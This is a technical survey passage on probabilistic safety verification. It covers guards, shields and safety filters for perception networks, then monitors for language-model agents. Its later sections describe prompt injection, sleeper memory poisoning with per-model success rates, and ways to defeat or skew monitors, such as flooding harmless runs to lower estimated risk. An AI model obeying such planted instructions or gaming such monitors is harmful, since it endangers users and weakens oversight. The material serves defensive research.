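The system almost never gives up in this model, because ten rejections in a row have probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the probability of giving up during this short run at around one in a million, and the program gives an even lower value. But both figures assume that each new image is independent of the previous ones. The aircraft doesn't move between attempts in the model, so a real camera would probably take nearly the same picture again. If one rejection always led to nine more, the probability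 of giving up would be 0.179 each time the system needed an image, and 0.55 over the four images in this run.

The study does not model an attacker. Someone who knows the network and the guard's patterns could look for an altered image that the network misreads but that matches no pattern. Such images exist, since the network gets the heading class wrong in 24% of the images that pass. Retrying helps this attacker, because if each altered image independently gets past the guard with probability 0.1, at least one of ten will do so with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. An attacker who only wants to stop the aircraft can instead produce images that match a pattern every time.

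### Telling the controller how far to trust the network

A guard that discards an image also discards whatever the network got right. DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, keeps every output and tells the controller which checks it passed. The study uses two:

- **Confidence:** the network gives its chosen class a probability of at least 0.8, after a correction for overconfidence.
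- **Local robustness:** no change to the input of Euclidean length 0.05 or less would alter the class.

With n checks there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of results, and each has its own confusion matrix. For a true class k, the probability that the network reports k̂ with check results v is

p(k, k̂, v) = (class-k inputs with output k̂ and results v) / (all class-k inputs)

The designer first writes a Markov model in which perception is perfect. A tool then adds the network's output k̂ and the check results v to the state, with their probabilities. The controller's rules may depend on k̂ and v but not on the true class k.

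One of the case studies is a robot that drives between waypoints. At each waypoint, another moving robot is nearby with probability 0.8, and then the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network predicts which it is, and the controller decides whether to wait five seconds and look again. If nothing is nearby, the robot drives on. With the published counts from 49,000 test inputs, the confidence check separates the outputs like this:

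| Network's output | Confidence check | Share of outputs | Probability of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Collision" | Passed | 12% | 0.82 |
| "Collision" | Failed | 27% | 0.46 |
| "Clear" | Failed | 16% | 0.10 |
| "Clear" | Passed | 44% | 0.02 |

A controller that receives only the network's output has to treat the first two rows alike. If it waits after a random 70% of "collision" outputs, the robot avoids a collision with probability 0.906 and takes 11.6 seconds on average to reach the next waypoint. With the same network, a controller that waits after every confident "collision" output and half of the others is slightly safer and faster, with a probability of 0.914 and an average time of 11.5 seconds.

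To find such rules, Calinescu and colleagues varied each waiting probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With one check there are four waiting probabilities, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers. They analysed each one with PRISM and discarded those with a probability below 0.9 of avoiding a collision. Of the rest, they kept the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other controller beats on safety or speed without doing worse on the other. The designer then picks a compromise from these.

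In the other case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate, skin response and data about the car. For each output and combination of check results, the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. It has to limit both the risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. With two checks, there are 8¹² ≈ 69 billion possible controllers, so Calinescu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far. The search took five hours on five processors.

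As Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) report in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, an earlier version of the study with less data for the robot, the checks brought the controllers closer to what perfect perception would allow. These are the average distances from the perfect-perception trade-offs, where lower is better:

| Checks | Robot | Driver attention |
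|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Local robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

Most of the benefit came from the first check. Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers assuming that the network is always right. Only two of the resulting trade-offs for the robot met the 0.9 requirement, and none for the driver met both limits. In simulated journeys, the robot's collision rate and travel time approached the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. This supports the model's calculations, but the same simulator had supplied the network's training and test data.

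### When the check itself is the target

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore the result. Even a check that is always wrong would help, since the controller could do the opposite of what it indicates. This guarantee holds only while the check results relate to the network's errors in the same way as in the test data. Their method, DeepDECS, assumes that the test data is representative and does not model an attacker.

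If an attacker forces every output of the robot's perception to be a confident "clear", the better of the two controllers above never waits, and the collision probability rises from 0.086 to 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2. If every output is a confident "collision" instead, the robot waits until the other robot has gone. That takes four waits on average, so the robot needs about 30 seconds to reach the next waypoint instead of 11.5.

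The robustness check makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. If an altered input passes, no change of length 0.05 or less would alter its class, so an attack that small can't both change the class and pass, though a larger one can. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which makes large but visually subtle changes to an image. The network mislabels the altered image, and the robustness check still certifies the wrong label. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it shows only that small changes to the image the network received wouldn't change the label, not that the label is right.

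An attacker can also make the check fail. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, 2021), poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certifiable predictions by up to 95 percentage points. A system that falls back on a human or a simpler program whenever certification fails would then do so most of the time.

### Shielding every state that the image might show

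A shield blocks actions whose computed risk is too high and leaves the controller free to choose among the rest. If perception is perfect, a model checker can build one by computing, for every state s and action a,

σ(s, a) = the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, if the system takes action a now

The shield allows action a in state s if σ(s, a) ≤ λ. Here σ(s, a) is the risk of taking a in s and then choosing the later actions that minimize risk, and λ is the highest risk the shield allows.

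With learned perception, the system doesn't know s. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, make the network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing how large such sets have to be. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Take images that played no part in training, and note the probability p that the network gives to the true state in each. The score of the image is 1 − p.
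2. Find a threshold that about 95% of the scores don't exceed.
3. For a new image, include every state whose own score is at or below the threshold.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its set contains the true state with probability at least 0.95. In general, the guarantee is

Pr[true state is in the set] ≥ 1 − α

for any α the user chooses. It needs no assumption about how good the network is, because a poor network simply produces larger sets. But the probability is an average over all images. The sets could miss the true state far more often in a rare and dangerous position, as long as they do better elsewhere.

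The conformal shield allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield allows it in every state in the set. Suppose every state in the set has the aircraft right of the line and heading either straight or right. Turning right could take it past the permitted angle, so the shield blocks a right turn but may still allow a left turn. If the set also contains "far left, heading left", where only a right turn is safe, the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck, and leave open whether the aircraft should then take another image, call an operator or do something else.

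### What the conformal shield guarantees

Their main theorem is about perfect perception. If the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′

whatever the controller chooses among the allowed actions. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.41 for five steps and 0.96 for thirty, so it's of little use for a long run. Earlier shields that compared each action with the safest one available gave no such bound at all, because even the safest action may be very dangerous.

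There is no corresponding theorem for imperfect perception. Scarbro and colleagues would like to show that each allowed action has σ ≤ λ with probability at least 1 − α. This would follow easily if the calibration images had the same distribution as the images the shielded system receives, but the distributions usually differ because the shield changes where the aircraft goes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

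They therefore measured the shield's effect with a model. They used a small simulated robot in place of the taxiing aircraft and collected 5,500 images, 15% of them for calibration. A confusion matrix recorded how often each true state led to each *set* of reported states, and PRISM computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing for runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the results with those for a shield that used only the network's single best guess.

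The conformal shield generally made failure less likely. Raising the coverage 1 − α from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.995 reduced failures further, but mainly by producing larger sets, which left the aircraft stuck more often. Compared with the ordinary shield, the aircraft was more likely to complete its run at 0.95 but less likely at the higher settings, because it got stuck so often.

An attacker breaks the assumption behind the coverage guarantee, since altered images don't come from the calibration distribution. If the network is confidently wrong, the set of predicted states may be small and leave out the true state, and the shield then allows dangerous actions. If the attacker makes the network give similar probabilities to many states, the set grows until the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues don't consider either case.

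### Bounding the state under attack

GUARDIAN, by Rober and colleagues, also looks for an action that is safe in every state the system might be in, but it computes those states from a limit on the attack. An ε-bounded attack changes each pixel by at most ε, so every pixel of the original image is within ε of the corresponding pixel in the image that the network received. A neural network verifier computes bounds on the network's estimates for all images within this range. The filter then widens these bounds by the largest error that the network makes without an attack.

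Suppose that, according to the bounds, the network would have placed an aircraft between 5 and 8 metres left of the centre line if it had seen the unaltered image, and that its estimates from unaltered images are never wrong by more than 1 metre. The aircraft is then between 4 and 9 metres left of the line. If the edge of the runway is 10 metres from the line, the filter has to find steering that is safe at both 4 and 9 metres.

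To decide which steering is safe, GUARDIAN uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbances. Let c(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of the runway. The value function satisfies

V(x) = min( c(x), max over controls u of min over disturbances d of V(next state) )

This resembles value iteration for a stochastic game, except that nothing is random. From state x onwards, the aircraft can guarantee a margin of at least V(x). If the controller's command keeps V at 0 or above for every possible state and disturbance, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the command that has the best worst-case outcome.

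Rober and colleagues prove that the true state then stays safe at every step if two conditions hold. First, near the boundary of the safe region, steering in one direction must help in all the states concerned. Second, the set of possible states must be small enough for the first condition to apply. An aircraft that might be near either edge of the runway would violate the second condition, because steering away from one edge takes it towards the other. The designer can check the first condition in advance, but the second depends on the image, so the system has to check it while running.

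The main test of GUARDIAN uses the simulated aircraft that left the runway under an attack with ε = 0.021. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. With GUARDIAN it stayed on the runway, and so did all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the images. For a few metres, the set of possible positions extended beyond the edge of the runway, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which was the correct response wherever in the set the aircraft was. Each step took 0.032 seconds to compute, within the 0.1 seconds available.

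In another test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, the attack was more effective on parts of the route. The sets grew there, and GUARDIAN kept the vehicle further from the boundary. A filter that relied on the estimate alone let the vehicle leave the safe region.

Unlike the other methods, GUARDIAN covers an attacker who knows the network and the filter completely, because the verifier's bounds hold for every change within ε. It also works whether or not errors come in runs. But it gives no probabilities, and somebody has to supply ε and the largest error the network makes when it isn't under attack. Rober and colleagues say that the designer can determine and verify this error in a calibration stage after training. For an outdoor camera, though, test images can't rule out errors larger than those already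 measured.

An attacker who exceeds ε can deceive the filter as well as the controller. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) describes an attack that falsifies sensor data so that a system seems to be well inside its safe region, which makes an ordinary safety filter accept unsafe commands. The attacker needs only to observe the state estimator's inputs and outputs, and can use them to learn a model of the estimator. In the paper's example, an inverted pendulum leaves its safe region despite the filter.

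An attacker who stays within ε may still be able to make the filter intervene constantly by choosing images for which the verifier's bounds are wide. Rober and colleagues guarantee only that the aircraft stays on the runway, not that it makes progress. If the set becomes too large for the second condition, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Adding attacks on the guard to the model

A modeller can represent both kinds of attack on a guard as choices in an MDP. Suppose the braking car has a guard and brakes whenever the guard rejects an image. An altered image of an obstacle hides it and passes the guard with probability q. An altered image of an empty road makes the guard reject it with probability r. The attacker's commands are then

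```
[] !stopped & obst & looks<3  -> q:(looks'=looks+1) + (1-q):(stopped'=true);
[] !stopped & !obst & looks<3 -> r:(stopped'=true) + (1-r):(looks'=looks+1);
```

and there are two questions to ask, one about collisions and one about needless stops:

```
Pmax=? [ F (obst & looks=3) ]
Pmax=? [ F (!obst & stopped) ]
```

Take one attacker who has never heard of the guard and another who has optimised the altered images against it. With illustrative values for q and r, and an attack on all three looks, the results are:

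| Attacker | q | r | Collision if there is an obstacle | Needless stop if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the guard | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.657 |
| Knows the guard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

Tests with known attacks give values like those in the first row, so they make the guard look much more effective than it is against an attacker who has studied it. Making the guard stricter lowers q but raises r, so the designer has to check both probabilities.

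Needless stops can also be dangerous. If one in a hundred causes a rear-end collision, an attacker who knows how the guard works can cause such a collision with probability 0.01 on a stretch of road with no obstacles. That is ten times the probability that the car hits a real obstacle when there is no guard or attacker.

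## Does the method carry over to agents built on language models?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer, for example by searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such agents, describes a loop of planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the agent's state. This is a closed loop, and its parts roughly match those of the braking car:

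| Part of the loop | Car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera image | Text, images and tool results that the model reads |
| Planning | Controller's choice to brake or drive on | The model's next action, usually a tool call |
| Change in the world | The car moves | A file changes or an email goes out |
| Data that an attacker can alter | Map entry | Document, web page or memory entry |

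The method carries over imperfectly because a language model reads text and chooses an action without outputting a state in between. A car's perception network does output a state, so engineers can count how often it is wrong. Text can also carry instructions. A sentence hidden in a web page can cause an email assistant to send the user's files to a stranger, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A sticker can hide an obstacle from a car, but it can't give the car a new destination. Because of these differences, most models of agents omit the perception abstraction and describe how often the agent moves from one situation to another.

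### Predicting trouble from past runs

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, present a monitor that intervenes before an agent does something dangerous. It works in four steps:

1. Record many runs of the agent.
2. Describe each moment by a few yes-or-no statements that matter for safety.
3. Count how often one combination of answers follows another, and turn the counts into a Markov chain. A small constant added to every physically possible transition keeps unobserved ones above zero.
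4. While the agent runs, look up the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state, and intervene if it exceeds a threshold.

In one example, an agent controls a simulated household robot, and the unsafe state is a fork inside a running microwave. At the start, the probability of reaching that state is 0.04, under the threshold of 0.05. Once the fork is in the microwave, the probability rises to 0.34, and the monitor intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on.

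The user in this example had asked the robot to heat the fork in the microwave, so the danger was clear from the start. But the state records only where the fork is and whether the microwave is on, so the instruction can't raise the predicted risk. Wang and Sun learn a separate chain for each task or environment, which should help but requires recorded runs of each one. They calculate that one example state in a ten-state chain needs about 1,087 observed transitions for 99% confidence that the probabilities from the chain are within 0.05 of the true ones. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves like a fixed Markov chain.

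They compared the monitor with AgentSpec, an earlier system of fixed rules that reacts only when a violation is imminent or has already happened:

| Protection | Runs with an unsafe state | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the risk exceeds 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop if the risk exceeds 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Ask the model to reconsider if the risk exceeds 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

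Stopping early prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also most completed tasks. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor did worse than the fixed rules on both counts. (The paper's abstract gives a completion rate of 80.4% for the last row, which is relative to the unprotected agent.)

With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor predicted the violation in all seven driving scenarios, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead. In one scenario, however, it would also raise the alarm on a clear road, because the chain gives a collision probability of 0.42 or 0.47 even when no pedestrian or vehicle with right of way is ahead. Predicting every violation is less impressive if the monitor also warns when there is no danger. With a threshold of 0.7, it predicted the violation in only one of the seven.

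### Updating the model while the agent works

An agent's behaviour can change after deployment, which makes a chain learned beforehand outdated. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani) instead updates an MDP while the agent runs. The developer defines the states, such as "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug". The actions are tool calls, and their outcome probabilities come from observed frequencies. A background process regularly passes the model to Storm.

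Koohestani demonstrates this on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs using 14 tools. In the paper's example, after the agent forms a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. Storm can compute the probability of a successful fix and the expected number of cycles. If the expected number of cycles is very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop and should be stopped.

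Koohestani uses the query Pmax to predict whether a fix will succeed, but Pmax assumes that the agent always picks the best tool. Suppose searching the code leads to a fix with probability 0.4 and looking for similar calls does so with probability 0.6. Pmax is then 0.6, but an agent with the choice frequencies above succeeds with probability 0.75 · 0.4 + 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.45. A forecast should weight each tool by how often the agent was observed to choose it.

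AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani doesn't evaluate it under attack. Studies that treat agent safety probabilistically are still rare, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one.

### Checking a language model's choices exactly

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extend COOL-MC, the tool that builds a Markov chain by querying a policy in every reachable state. Here the policy is a language model. The tool describes state s in a prompt I(s), the model f answers, and a parser O turns the answer into an action:

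π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

One test uses a frozen lake of 4 by 4 cells with four holes, where the agent slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth model never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its chain has only four states and the goal is at least six moves from the start.

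The language models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so these failures are little evidence about today's much stronger agents. The more lasting result is that the check works, although it covers only one combination of model, prompt wording, parser and seed. It also needs a complete model of the environment and an agent that ignores its own history. The time it takes depends mostly on the language model. Building and checking the lake's chain took 3 seconds with the fastest of the four models that fell in, but more than four hours with one that reasons at length before answering.

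### When one text affects many steps

An injected sentence usually stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each action, so it can influence every later step. Suppose an agent obeys an injected instruction with probability 0.1 at each of three steps:

| Event | Steps are independent | A text works every time or never | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys at least once | 0.271 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
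| Agent obeys all three times | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As with the braking car's missed detections, assuming independence can make the estimated probability of three successes in a row a hundred times too low. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that, for repeated runs in general, a shared hidden condition raises the probability that all of them succeed and lowers the probability that at least one does.

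Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute a bound like the one in the last column. Their monitor checks each tool call before it runs. In their example, an agent removes private data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The probability of a leak is

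0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272 if everything is independent

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.300 in the worst case

The worst case occurs if the redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not. A company that blocks messages with a risk of 0.30 or more would block this message only under the second calculation. The difference is greater if the agent runs the same redaction tool twice. If the two runs fail independently, the probability that both fail is p², but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true value may be p.

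Computing the exact worst-case risk requires searching all joint distributions of the uncertain facts, and n facts have 2ⁿ combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only pairs of facts, and prove that it never understates the risk. In tests on sequences of shell commands, the approximation blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold of 0.2, while random sampling that assumed independence blocked only 60%. The error probabilities were random numbers, so these experiments test the calculation and not the protection of real files.

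This monitor evaluates an action that the agent has already proposed, whereas Wang and Sun's monitor predicts what the agent will do. This monitor therefore needs no probabilities for the language model's behaviour. However, its bound can rise to 1 in long runs. If an email combines ten files that are each sensitive with probability 0.1, the worst-case risk is 1, compared with 0.65 if the files are independent.

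### An injected instruction in four stages

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measures how far injected text gets. The study covers 950 runs with five language models, including 256 controls without an attack. Each injected text contains a unique code, which lets Wang record four stages:

- **Exposed:** the code appears in something that the agent reads.
- **Persisted:** the agent writes it to memory.
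- **Relayed:** a second agent reads it from that memory.
- **Executed:** the code appears in an outgoing message.

In one scenario, the first agent summarises a poisoned web page and the second sends a report based on the summary. When GPT-5-mini played both roles, the code reached memory in 3 of 20 runs, and in all three it went on to the last stage. These results give a small Markov chain, in which stages 1 to 4 are those above and stage 5 is a harmless end:

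```
[] stage=0 -> 0.01:(stage'=1) + 0.99:(stage'=5);
[] stage=1 -> 0.15:(stage'=2) + 0.85:(stage'=5);
[] stage=2 -> (stage'=3);
[] stage=3 -> (stage'=4);
```

| Transition | Probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start to exposed | 0.01 | Invented for this example |
| Exposed to persisted | 0.15 | Measured, 3 of 20 runs |
| Persisted to relayed | 1 | Measured, 3 of 3 runs |
| Relayed to executed | 1 | Measured, 3 of 3 runs |

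The query P=? [ F stage=4 ] returns 0.0015, which is the 0.01 probability that a page is poisoned multiplied by the 0.15 probability that a poisoned page leads to stage 4. Nobody measured the 0.01, because Wang gave the agent a poisoned page in every attacked run of this scenario. The 95% interval for the 0.15 is 0.05 to 0.36, so even if one page in a hundred is poisoned, the result could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0036.

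Other models behaved very differently in the same scenario. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat each executed the instruction in all 8 runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each kept it out of memory in all 20 runs. A modeller who enters 0 as the attack's success rate against a Claude model gets a computed risk of exactly 0, although 20 runs without a successful attack are compatible with a rate of up to 0.16.

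Wang's tests with poisoned PDF files suggest that rates measured for separate stages can't always be combined to predict how an untested pair of agents will behave. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles, the instruction reached the second agent in 3 of 3 runs, but the agent never obeyed it. When DeepSeek wrote the memory instead, the same second agent obeyed in 3 of 3. Multiplying DeepSeek's rate for passing the instruction on (1) by GPT-4o-mini's rate for obeying it (0) would have predicted no successful attacks. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copies the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrases it. If so, the state "relayed" has to include the wording. With three runs per pair, the difference could also be chance.

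### Instructions that wait in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent may save an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and follow it in a later session, when the web page it came from is gone. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning. In a probabilistic model, the poisoned note is a variable that keeps its value from one session to the next, like the false entry in the car's map.

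In July 2026, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted instructions in the memory files of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They then gave the agents harmless tasks and counted how often the agents followed the planted instruction, with ten trials per entry:

| Model | Add code that prints a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend a certain credit card |
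|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

These rates apply only once the instruction is in memory. Gadgil and colleagues didn't measure how often an attacker can get it there, and their early attempts through outside content did not easily succeed. Calculating a rate for the whole attack would also require that probability.

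Refusing an instruction doesn't remove it. In a sequence of three sessions, Opus 4.7 never added the code that prints the key, but it left the instruction in the file in all ten trials. A user who later switches to a weaker model is then exposed to it. Suppose a planted instruction works in 10% of sessions. If it stays in memory, it works at least once in 20 sessions with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. If the agent deletes it in a fifth of the sessions where it refuses, the probability x that it ever works satisfies

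x = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 · x

which gives x = 0.36.

This calculation assumes the same success rate in every session, but in the experiments the rate changed between sessions. With Haiku 4.5, the attack on the key succeeded in 60% of first attempts and 100% of later ones, because the first session had left similar code in the project. The success rate for installing the package fell from 80% to 10%, because the package was already there. A realistic model therefore needs variables for the project's files as well as the agent's memory.

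### Choosing states for an agent with a long history

Position and speed are an obvious choice of state for a car, but there is no equally obvious choice for an agent that reads web pages and terminal outputs. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues that the useful description depends on the agent's goal. Koohestani has developers define the states by hand, *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help find them, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* groups similar steps automatically. Because the states can be defined differently, the same logs can produce different chains with different risks.

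A poor choice of states can hide an attack. Suppose one web page in a hundred contains an injected instruction, which the agent obeys half the time. If the chain uses the single state "has read a web page" for both clean and poisoned pages, it gives a risk of 0.005. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 then never intervenes, even when the agent has just read a poisoned page and the true risk is 0.5.

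The Markov property is also doubtful, because a language model's next action can depend on anything in its context. Gadgil and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 installed the flawed package in 70% of trials when that attack came first, but in none when it followed the attack on the private key. Wang found DeepSeek runs in which the agent finished its legitimate task first, then obeyed the injected instruction up to 12 steps after reading it.

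*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests before anyone relies on such a chain. One compares the predicted and observed times to success. The other checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. On 15 artificial data sets where it did help, the first test rejected none and the second rejected all 15. But the second test looks back only one extra step, so it may miss the effect of an instruction that the agent read 12 steps earlier. The study used artificial traces, so its results don't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

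### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

An average over attacks can understate the risk when the attacker can choose among them. Without a defence, DeepSeek executed the injected instruction in 17 of 68 attacked text runs, or 25%. It did so in 0 of 24 runs when the text was in its memory from the start, but in 8 of 8 when the text arrived in a tool result. In an MDP where the attacker chooses the route, these rates give a maximum probability of execution of 1 instead of 0.25.

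Even that maximum covers only the texts someone has tried. Koohestani considers exhaustive verification of large language models computationally infeasible, so certified bounds like those for small perception networks aren't available for the untried ones. Gadgil and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who adapted to the defence they faced got past 12 published ones, with success rates above 90%.

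An attacker can also target the monitor's estimates. Suppose a system that learns during operation has recorded 100 runs through a certain state, and 34 of them ended badly. If the attacker then causes 900 harmless runs through the same state, the estimated risk falls from 0.34 to 0.034, below a threshold of 0.05, although the dangerous runs are as dangerous as before.

The worst-case bound of Solko-Breslin and colleagues holds for any correlation between errors, but it assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. An attacker who can reword a secret until the redaction tool misses it breaks this assumption. In the two-file example, redaction then always fails, and the worst-case probability of a leak rises from 0.3 to 1.
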